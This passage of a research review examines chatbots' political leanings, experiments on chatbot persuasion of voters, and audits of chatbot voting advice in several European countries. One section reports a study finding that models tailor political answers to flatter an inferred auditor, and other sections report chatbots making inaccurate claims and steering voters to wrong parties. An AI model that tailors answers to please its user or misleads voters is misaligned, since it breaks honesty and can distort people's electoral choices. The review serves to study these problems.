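The most consistent models in this test power two of the most popular chatbots. If other models become as consistent, arbitrary differences between languages should shrink, which would benefit Romansh speakers. Each model's influence would also become more uniform across countries.

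### Flattering the presumed auditor

All these tests rely on models answering voters as they answer researchers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) challenge this assumption in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Models tend to tell people what they want to hear. If a model infers from a bare list of political questions that it is talking to a left-wing academic, its left-wing answers may be partly tailored to that person.

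Researchers tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, a separate 25-question political quiz, and 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the Pew questions, so they could calculate which party's supporters each model was closer to.

With no information about the person asking, every model leaned left on all three instruments. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements on the compass that express a right-wing view and 20 that express a left-wing one, so a model that tended to agree with everything would come out slightly right-wing instead. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, the models gave answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

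The researchers then repeated those 500 questions, each preceded by "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, and all six models were closer to Republicans overall. When the sentence named a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to between 85% and 93%. On the study's main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

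That ratio is less striking than it seems, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions can move left only on the remaining quarter. The models moved 10 to 17 percentage points to the left and 28 to 62 points to the right, a substantial part of the available room in both directions.

A follow-up test asked the models what the person asking wanted to hear. On 30 highly partisan questions, with no information about that person, they chose the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time and the one Republicans prefer 11%. When they had to describe that person, 94% of their descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. This fits the flattery explanation, though a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer.

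This explanation has two difficulties. The phrase "As a conservative Republican" can be read as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift probably comes from this. Also, if the left-wing answers were mainly meant to please academics, they should have largely disappeared when the person was introduced as an ordinary American answering a survey, but the models moved right by only about 7% as much as they did for the conservative Republican. A student doing homework got practically the same answers as someone who gave no introduction. The leaning therefore seems real for people who don't reveal their politics, but an unreliable guide to the answers other people get.

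People can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. *Framing the Narrative* found that, across ten models, opposing vocabularies, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", moved the answers apart by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Opposing assumptions in the question moved them apart by 1.14 points. The effect also appeared when models wrote freely instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Among the personal details the researchers supplied, stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education.

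### A measurement that would settle the dispute

On general political questions, leading models from different companies mostly lean towards liberal and centre-left positions across the main Western languages. The evidence does not show that this leaning extends to every concrete decision, to smaller languages or to users whose politics the model can guess. Whether one model pushes many electorates the same way depends on how often each of these situations occurs, which none of these studies measured.

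A better test would start with questions that voters in each country actually ask, in their own words and languages, and put them to the chatbot as the public uses it, with web search switched on. Judges from each country's main parties would rate the written answers. The researchers would then weight the results by how many users reveal their politics:

average leaning = sum over groups of (share of users × leaning of the answers they get)

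In a hypothetical country, 60% of users reveal nothing about themselves and get answers that lean 10 points to the left. 20% sound left-wing and get answers 20 points to the left, and 20% sound right-wing and get answers 30 points to the right. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 30, or 4 points to the left. A standard test gives the model no information about the user, so it would have measured a lean of 10 points to the left.

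Repeating this in twenty or thirty countries would show whether the averages fall on the same side of each country's own politics. The providers would have to cooperate, because only they know what voters ask and how many reveal their views. If most of the averages fell on the same side, the fear of correlated influence would be well founded. If they were scattered around zero, a provider might still treat some groups of voters unfairly, but it would not be tilting many elections in one direction.

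## Whether a default leaning changes how people vote

A model that leans the same way in thirty countries affects their elections only if its answers change votes. Most experiments on chatbots and voters test directed persuasion, because it is easy to tell a chatbot to argue for a candidate and measure the result. The influence of a model without such instructions is harder to study, because the model may lean only slightly, and people who change their minds after talking to it may have learned something rather than been swayed by its leaning.

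### Chatbots told to back a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and another on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. In the American experiment, people rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and named the policy or personal trait that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot told to promote one candidate, and rated their preference again.

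| Vote | Participants | Gap in preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots (out of 100) | Accuracy of the chatbots' claims (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 22.5 lower when arguing for Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | about 2 lower for the Conservative, Pierre Poilievre |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | about 6 lower for the right-wing candidate, Karol Nawrocki |
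| Massachusetts | 501 | 22.7, among the 193 without a strong initial view | no clear difference |

The gap compares people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates, so the average effect of one chatbot is about half as large, or roughly a point and a half in the United States. Most of the movement came from people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. According to Science in Poland, a pro-Harris chatbot discussing policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. The gap was about twice as large when the conversation was about policy rather than personality.

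The effects were much larger where people knew less about the choice. David Rand, who worked on the study, points out in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that American voters had known both candidates for years, whereas Canadian campaigns are short. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since few people have firm opinions about psychedelics. Even strong opponents of legalisation moved 14.8 points towards it after talking to a chatbot that supported it, compared with those who talked to a control chatbot. The American presidential result may therefore be a poor guide to contests with unfamiliar candidates or many small parties.

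People's stated votes changed too. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada the equivalent figures were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The American chatbots also made their candidate's supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote, but the Canadian ones had no clear effect on this.

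When Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, they estimated that 34% of each person's immediate change in preference remained. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, treat this as an answer to critics who expect such changes to vanish, but the evidence is weaker than that. The 34% figure compares each person's later change with the earlier one. When Lin and colleagues compared the two groups directly, about a quarter of the original gap remained, and it could easily have been due to chance. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for her, but there was no matching result for Trump. Since 16% of the participants had dropped out and the remaining effect was small, the follow-up could have missed a real difference.

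The researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts and used another AI model to rate the accuracy of their claims. Twelve other models also scored lower when they argued for Trump, so the American gap did not seem to come from one faulty chatbot. On average, a panel of 801 Democrats and Republicans agreed with the ratings of all 80 statements they checked. But the rater also marked down one-sidedness, so the scores measure more than factual errors. It gave a passage praising Harris's transparency 0 out of 100, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased".

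### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested which features of a chatbot make it more persuasive. The researchers told 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The study had 76,977 participants, enough to detect quite small differences.

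Bigger models persuaded people more, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training. But this pattern was not reliable among models that companies had already trained for public use. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which is more than the 3.2 points the study estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. A provider's routine retraining can therefore change how persuasive its chatbot is, even if no one intends it to.

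The researchers also built a system that generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3 points, but only 0.6 to the commercial models' effect. Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4 points, which suggests that fears of chatbots exploiting personal data to sway voters are exaggerated, at least for now.

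Factual claims mattered more. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

This also reduced accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62% when it was told to provide information, against 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive. They estimate that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed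 by 26.1 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

If chatbots persuade people mainly by presenting facts, a chatbot might persuade them without being told to. An ordinary answer about a party's tax plan can contain a dozen claims. If most of them favour the plan, the answer resembles the most effective kind of argument in this experiment, even though the voter only asked for information.

### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

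*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether a model's default leaning influences voters. While Joe Biden was still expected to face Trump, the researchers asked 935 registered American voters to divide 100 points between the two men. Then 695 of them discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote down their political thoughts without using a chatbot. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in conversation, whichever candidate the voter supported.

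Biden's average share of the points rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters, but stayed at 93.1 among his own supporters. The three models increased his share by 1.5 to 2.3 points relative to the group that only wrote down their thoughts.

Potter and colleagues emphasise a larger number, the growth in Biden's lead in votes from 0.7% to 4.6%. But they counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden vote, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to his lead. The average change of 1.6 points better measures how far people moved.

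It is also unclear whether the models' leaning caused the change. Llama 3 favoured Biden the most and GPT-4 the least, yet GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect and Llama 3 the smallest. These differences in effect were within the margin of error. Undecided voters moved further towards Biden when the answers favoured him more. But some Trump supporters seemed more open to answers they considered fair, and a few became more hostile to Biden after getting answers they saw as propaganda. A strong leaning may therefore drive away voters whom a milder one could have moved.

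Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether the leaning itself matters. They measured the positions of 43 models and picked the most liberal and most conservative ones on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On gun control, for example, GPT-4o was among the liberal models and Grok 4.3 among the conservative ones. Then 1,523 Americans said whether they supported a proposal on each topic, usually after a three-minute conversation with one of these models. The researchers gently instructed the model to argue for its side in some conversations, and in others told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

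The instruction made a difference of 10.6 percentage points. Without it, people moved towards the model's side by −0.2 points, which is effectively no movement. Aldahoul and colleagues express the uncertainty as an odds ratio between 0.82 and 1.17, where 1 means no effect. In their other results, a change of one in the natural logarithm of the odds ratio corresponds to about 9 percentage points. The plausible range is therefore roughly

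9 × ln(0.82) ≈ −1.8 to 9 × ln(1.17) ≈ +1.4 points

If the "conservative" models also leaned somewhat left, both groups could have moved left by the same amount, and this comparison would not have detected it. The researchers therefore also compared each group with people who had no conversation or had talked to a model told to present both sides. They again found no clear shift, which makes a large shared shift unlikely.

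A leaning that appears in tests may not reach users very often. Aldahoul and colleagues measured the models' positions by having them play roles such as an American voter. They also gave newer models political questions from real ChatGPT conversations. Other AI models judged between 64% and 80% of the newer models' answers to be neutral, though they rated more answers liberal than conservative for every model. The judges often disagreed, so these percentages are rough. Even so, many voters who ask a single question may receive an answer with no detectable slant.

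A company could also build a slant into a model without telling it to argue. An early experiment by Fisher and another group of colleagues used one model with far-left views and one with far-right views. Potter and colleagues report that both shifted people's decisions on unfamiliar topics towards the model's ideology. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) adds that the models changed how people divided a public budget, even when the slant went against the person's own party. Recognising the bias gave people little protection, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison found that an explicit partisan warning made a chatbot less persuasive. Fisher's models were far more partisan than an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment is better evidence of what a provider could do than of what current defaults do.

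The experiments by Hewitt, Luettgau and their colleagues suggest that conversations with a model can also change opinions for reasons unrelated to its leaning. A voter who changes her mind after learning an accurate fact has little reason to complain, so not every change of opinion should count as harm from a slanted chatbot.

### From a survey to an election

An effect measured minutes after a conversation may not affect how someone votes. Paid survey participants may also differ from people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics. Those who choose to ask probably trust AI more, which could make them easier to influence. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, people who were more excited than worried about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while those who distrusted it moved only 1.0. But people who pay little attention to politics may be easier to persuade and yet never ask a chatbot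 a political question.

Researchers also choose the topic and usually set the length of the conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), another experiment in directed persuasion, allowed up to 500 seconds for a discussion of the minimum wage or of university fees for immigrants. Outside an experiment, a voter might ask only one question, or none. But people who start talking may continue for longer than expected. The British participants in the large persuasion experiment could stop after two turns but continued for about seven on average.

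The experiments also measure opinions or intended votes, not actual votes. Someone who has just read several arguments for Harris may say she will vote for Harris, then vote for the party she has always supported. She may also give the answer she thinks the researchers want. American participants in Lin and colleagues' study read beforehand that the AI was neutral. Nature Asia (2025) says participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, but in the American experiment the researchers disclosed this only afterwards. The secrecy made the experiment more like ordinary use, though participants could still guess its purpose because the chatbot praised one candidate for three rounds.

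The effects also fade. In the large British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A conversation in September would therefore affect a November election less than one held the night before the vote.

Repeated use could work in the other direction. Suppose each conversation moves a user by one point, a third of that remains a month later, and she has one such conversation a month. Over time the effect approaches

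1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 points

With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the effect would exceed 4 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely if the chatbot keeps repeating the same arguments. But the experiments that measured a single short session can't show how quickly the effect levels off.

Finally, participants in an experiment usually hear from no other source after the chatbot. During a campaign, a voter also sees advertisements, reads the news and argues with relatives. Some of these messages will move her back toward her original view, and others may repeat what the chatbot told her.

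### How chatbots compare with campaigns

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. They concluded that the best estimate of its effect on whom Americans choose in general elections is zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds long before an election, but those effects faded. Since even deliberate efforts to win votes usually fail, an accidental leaning in a chatbot seems unlikely to change how people vote.

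Vargiu and Nai draw a different conclusion from Lin and colleagues' results and the large British experiment. They put the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point and think AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". But they are comparing Kalla and Broockman's research on real campaigns with chatbot experiments that asked people for their views immediately after a conversation.

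Experiments that show people an advertisement and question them immediately afterwards are a fairer comparison. Aldahoul and colleagues cite one in which advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points, too little to rule out chance. Another found average effects of 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020 in American contests below the presidential level. Lin and colleagues' chatbots changed stated votes for Harris and Trump by 2.1 and 1.4 points, within the same range. The Canadian results were clearly larger.

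Advertisements that change stated votes by a point or two in a survey can have little effect in a real campaign, and the same may be true of chatbots. But canvassers and advertisers approach voters uninvited, whereas a voter chooses to ask a chatbot a question. She may therefore pay more attention to the answer, and she may ask while she is still undecided. Kalla and Broockman's result is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot's default leaning has a large effect, but it doesn't prove that it has none.

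### How large default influence could be

American estimates of how far one conversation with a chatbot that wasn't told to persuade moves people range from about zero to two points towards the model's side. The lower figure deserves more weight because it comes from a larger experiment, with newer models, that tested the effect of the leaning itself. However, it is about policies, while the higher figure, from Potter and colleagues, is about candidates. Neither was measured in a country with a different party system.

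To estimate the effect at the high end, suppose 13% of an electorate (the share in Luettgau and colleagues' survey who had recently asked a chatbot about politics) has one relevant conversation a month before the vote. If 2% of those voters switch from party B to party A and a third of the switches last, about 0.09% of the electorate (0.13 × 0.02 × 1/3) would change sides, and the margin would move by 0.17 points. This is much less than the 0.8 points in the earlier invented example, but it could still decide a very close election.

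These figures do not give a defensible range for a whole campaign. They leave out repeated conversations, and 13% is an upper limit from one country in 2024. More people may now ask chatbots about elections, and each conversation could have more influence when the candidates are little known. If the effect is zero, as it is at the low end of the range, wider use would not change any votes. The evidence so far does not show that default leanings change election results, but it can't rule out that they occasionally do.

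There is stronger evidence that a provider could influence voters if it chose to. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, models with no detectable influence became persuasive when given a gentle instruction. A company can add such an instruction to its system prompt without retraining the model. A slant subtle enough to escape notice would probably persuade fewer people, but the result still supports the argument from non-domination, even if present defaults have no effect.

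### The missing field experiment

A field experiment could measure how a chatbot's current default leaning affects votes. Several months before an election, a provider would recruit people who already ask its chatbot about politics. It would randomly give half of them the usual version and half a version whose answers judges from all the main parties had rated as fair. Participants would consent in advance but not know which version they had. They would use the chatbot as they normally do, so the results would reflect repeated conversations, effects that fade over time, and competing messages.

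Potter and colleagues worry about the ethics of field experiments with voters. This design reduces that concern, because nobody would receive a more slanted chatbot than the one they already use. Independent researchers would have to control the random assignment and the data, since the provider would have an interest in finding no effect. At the start, they would ask people how they intended to vote, and after the election they would ask how they had voted. By including a third group who agreed not to use chatbots for politics, they could also measure the combined effect of the chatbot's leaning and whatever people learn from it.

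The experiment would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* in a party's vote share, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each of the two main groups would need about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²

people. Here *R*² is the share of the variation in final votes that people's original intentions already explain. For a difference of half a percentage point, *d* is 0.005. If the researchers knew nothing about people's earlier intentions, they would need about 157,000 people in each group. If those intentions explained three quarters of the variation, about 39,000 would be enough. A university would struggle to recruit that many regular users of one chatbot, but a provider as large as OpenAI could invite them directly.

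## What voters ask chatbots and what advice they get

Only a chatbot's provider can see how many of its users ask about an election, so everyone else has to rely on surveys. These may measure how many people are willing to consult a chatbot, how many use one to look up a candidate's record, or how many ask it whom to vote for. A chatbot has to choose between parties only when a voter asks for a recommendation, and surveys provide very little evidence of how often that happens.

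### How many people ask

AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,220 people by a group of Dutch universities before the election of 29 October 2025. For the American midterms of 2026, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers 1,892 registered voters and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) covers 1,036 adults. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults about chatbots more generally. Anchor Change cites a figure for people in Britain who looked up the spring 2026 elections.

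| Source | Place and date | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoSoc | Netherlands, before the October 2025 election | How likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% likely, 13% maybe, 77% unlikely |
| Pew Research Center | United States, February 2026 | Using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Caucus AI | United States, May 2026 | How likely they were to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% very or somewhat likely |
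| AP-NORC | United States, July and August 2026 | How often they got information about the government from a chatbot | 11% daily, another 11% weekly |
| AP-NORC | United States, July and August 2026 | Where they went first to check news about the midterms | 4% a chatbot, 37% an internet search |
| Anchor Change | United Kingdom, 2026 | Using an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about the elections | about 20% |

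The Dutch and Caucus AI figures measure willingness, and the others measure use for information. None of them measure whether people had requested a recommendation. The Dutch question comes closest, but someone who only wants a housing policy explained could also say yes. AlgoSoc estimates that 1.8 million people could be asking for voting advice, which is a tenth of the Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be about 1.35 million.

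The British figure also covers AI search, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for chatbots alone. Many people see an AI summary above their search results without choosing to use a chatbot. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who expected to use a chatbot.

Young people are the most likely to consult chatbots. In the Netherlands, 17% of those aged 18 to 34 expected to, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. The Caucus AI poll found a similar age gap, and also that only 9% of voters undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. If chatbots mainly reach people who have already picked a party, their advice can change fewer votes in a general election, though it may still matter in primaries and local contests.

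### What they ask

In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates, and check viral claims. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates who belong to Donald Trump's movement. ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose, but not to tell him how to vote.

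When Johnson raised immigration, ChatGPT listed what the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and said it had avoided assigning her standard Democratic positions without evidence. This was sensible, but Johnson still got a fuller account of Capito. When a race gets little coverage, a chatbot's answers can favour the candidate with more text online.

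Some voters get a direct recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two of the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the mayor, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. If Bass was already certain to finish in the top two, a vote for Raman would have done more to block Pratt. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt was eliminated.

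Claude's political leaning can't explain much here, since the voter had stated her own politics and her goal. She needed accurate information about the polls and the voting rules.

### Tests with invented voters

Auditors can test a chatbot's voting advice by inventing voters whose best-matching party is already known. They give the chatbot each voter's views, ask it to recommend a party and count how often it names the right one.

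The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice in October 2025. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check*, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, and compared their advice with that of the voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas. In over 56% of cases, and over 80% for one chatbot, the first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the alliance of Greens and Labour. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for the alliance. The chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP or Denk first, even when a profile exactly matched one of these parties.

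That parliament had 15 parties. If the profiles covered them evenly, a chatbot that made no mistakes would have put one of the two favoured parties first about 13% of the time (2/15), so the actual result was about four times too high. But about 39% of real voters chose one of those two parties in 2023, so the chatbots' answers to a cross-section of the Dutch public would look less distorted than the audit's headline figure suggests.

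But some of the parties that lost out in the chatbots' advice had substantial support. The CDA won 18 of the 150 seats about a week after the authority published its warning. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots put first much less often than their two favourites, came first in the election.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) ran a smaller test before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, described in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers created five profiles, each of which copied one party's positions from a draft of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. They gave each profile to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, in clean sessions with Hungarian settings, and asked either "Who should I vote for?" or how closely, as a percentage, the views matched each party. They repeated each combination of profile, chatbot and question ten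 times, which produced 200 answers.

The preliminary results cover Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years under Viktor Orbán, and its main challenger, Tisza. When the researchers asked for voting advice, the chatbots treated the two profiles very differently:

| Chatbot | Named Fidesz as the best match for the Fidesz profile | Named Tisza as the best match for the Tisza profile | Mentioned Tisza at all to the Tisza profile |
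|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as a closest match. DK was a small left-wing party with little chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament. A Tisza supporter who followed this advice would probably have wasted a list vote and helped Fidesz. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, with 55.8% of the domestic list vote according to Political Capital. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* (Simon, Liberties) does not claim that the chatbots affected the result.

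Gemini's gap between the two parties is far too large to be chance. If ChatGPT recognised both profiles equally well, a gap as large as the one it showed would appear about one time in 30. However, each party's ten answers all came from a single profile, so they don't show how a chatbot would treat Tisza supporters with a different mix of opinions. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, which covers the full report, puts ChatGPT's failure rate for the Tisza profile at 90% rather than 100%, a difference of one answer in ten.

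Both chatbots often began by saying that they could not tell anyone how to vote or calculate an exact match, then ranked the parties anyway. Liberties suggests that such a caveat may make the rest of the answer more credible because it sounds careful. This is plausible, but the audit could not test it because it had no human readers.

The percentages were as unreliable as the advice. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist Party at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. It gave percentages for many parties but never for Tisza.

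A few days before the same election, reporters at the fact-checking site Lakmusz put misleading campaign claims into their questions to chatbots, asking, for example, whom to vote for to stop Brussels from taking away extra pension payments. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's messages in five of eight answers, and Gemini accepted the error in half. ChatGPT and Copilot made no such mistakes with Fidesz's messages. With Tisza's messages, Copilot made errors in five answers and the other three chatbots in one each. Depending on which chatbot they used, voters who believed one side's propaganda could have seen it corrected or confirmed.

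### Real German voters, simulated advice

The German test in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* avoids one weakness of the Dutch and Hungarian profiles, because it uses the opinions of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election. They had given their views on taxes, immigration and climate policy from 1 to 11, and rated how important each issue was to them. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each person should vote for. They compared its answers with a formula that scores each party by its distance from the voter:

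match = −∑ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

A score of zero is the best possible match, and disagreement counts for more on issues the voter cares about. Political scientists in an expert survey supplied the parties' positions.

Gemini picked the same party as the formula for 68% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with 19% under the formula, and Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the pro-business FDP. Gemini recommended the Social Democrats to most of the people whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. It thus usually chose a party on the same side of politics as the formula's choice, but often a different one.

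For just over half of voters, the party Gemini chose matched their three opinions better than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it matched them worse. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. These results are encouraging, but the comparison favours Gemini because the score is based only on the three issues Gemini used to choose a party, while people also vote for other reasons, such as a leader's competence and a party's record in office.

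The formula is also an imperfect standard. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) cites research on Switzerland's Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions, weights and measures of distance substantially changed the recommendations. Some of Gemini's disagreements with the formula may therefore be defensible. It is harder to defend the chatbot's failure to mention a party when the profile copies that party's positions exactly, as happened in Hungary.

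### Denmark's two experiments

A Danish study best separates a model's own politics from its advice, because it measured both. In February and March 2026, researchers from CAISA, Denmark's national centre for AI in society, collected answers from models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They first had the models give their own answers to a questionnaire for election candidates. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that all the models came out at the centre or to its left, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

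The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party for each. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates, and the right-wing, low-tax Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The models had no web search or background material, so the study tested what they had learned in training. A chatbot that looked up the parties' programmes might do better.

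### Facts about how to vote

American tests have focused on whether chatbots get election facts right. Matching a voter to a party is fairly easy when the choice is between one Democrat and one Republican, but a voter can still get the date or the registration rules wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* reports a test of ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions about registration, polling places, mail voting and candidates. The answers were incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving. According to States United's announcement of the results, the two services directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

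Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure includes answers it considered biased or badly sourced, so it isn't a rate of factual errors.

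According to Anchor Change, the British think tank Demos found misinformation in 34% of chatbots' answers about three constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election. The chatbots invented scandals, gave wrong dates and incorrectly told voters they needed identification at polling stations. A mistake about dates or identification could stop someone from voting without favouring any party's policies. On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still making factual errors and recommending candidates.

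### A leaning is not the same as a wrong match

A *party-matching error* happens when a chatbot recommends a party other than the one that best fits the voter's stated views, regardless of which party the model's own answers favour. A model can make many such errors without having a political leaning, and could in principle have a strong leaning without making any.

Suppose five parties stand at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a left–right scale, and each is the best match for a fifth of a chatbot's users. The chatbot recommends the party at −2 to everyone on the left, the party at 2 to everyone on the right, and each of the two to half the centrists. Those two parties then get all the recommendations, instead of the 40% they would get if the chatbot recommended each user's best match. The average position of the recommended parties is still 0, so a test that relies on this average would not detect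 a left or right leaning.

No single political leaning explains the results from the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark and Hungary. The Dutch chatbots directed many right-wing voters to the PVV, whereas a left-leaning adviser should have moved them towards the left. In Germany, Gemini's largest error favoured a far-right party. In Denmark, models that placed themselves near the Social Democrats recommended Liberal Alliance too often. In Hungary, by contrast, ChatGPT often sent Tisza's supporters to a party on the left.

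The companies' neutrality tests would miss this problem. A chatbot can write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans and still never recommend the CDA to a Dutch voter who agrees with that party on everything. Her complaint is that she asked a factual question about which party matched her views and got a wrong answer, not that the chatbot has opinions.

Errors in matching voters to parties don't seem to push several countries in one ideological direction, as a shared leaning could. Within a country, however, a model's mistakes about the parties can affect every user who asks, and the same few parties lose each time. Using models from different companies may not correct this, since the combined advice of four chatbots in the Dutch test was concentrated on two parties.

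### Why chatbots pick the wrong party

One explanation is that models are trained on more text about well-known parties, which makes them more likely to recommend those parties. This fits the AfD, Fidesz and the two Dutch parties, which were leading the forecasts. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick a party that seems a "safe choice" for one end of the spectrum.

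Fame can't be the whole explanation, though. The Dutch chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young party with relatively little coverage. The Danish ones neglected Venstre, which has led many governments, but recommended the much newer Moderates.

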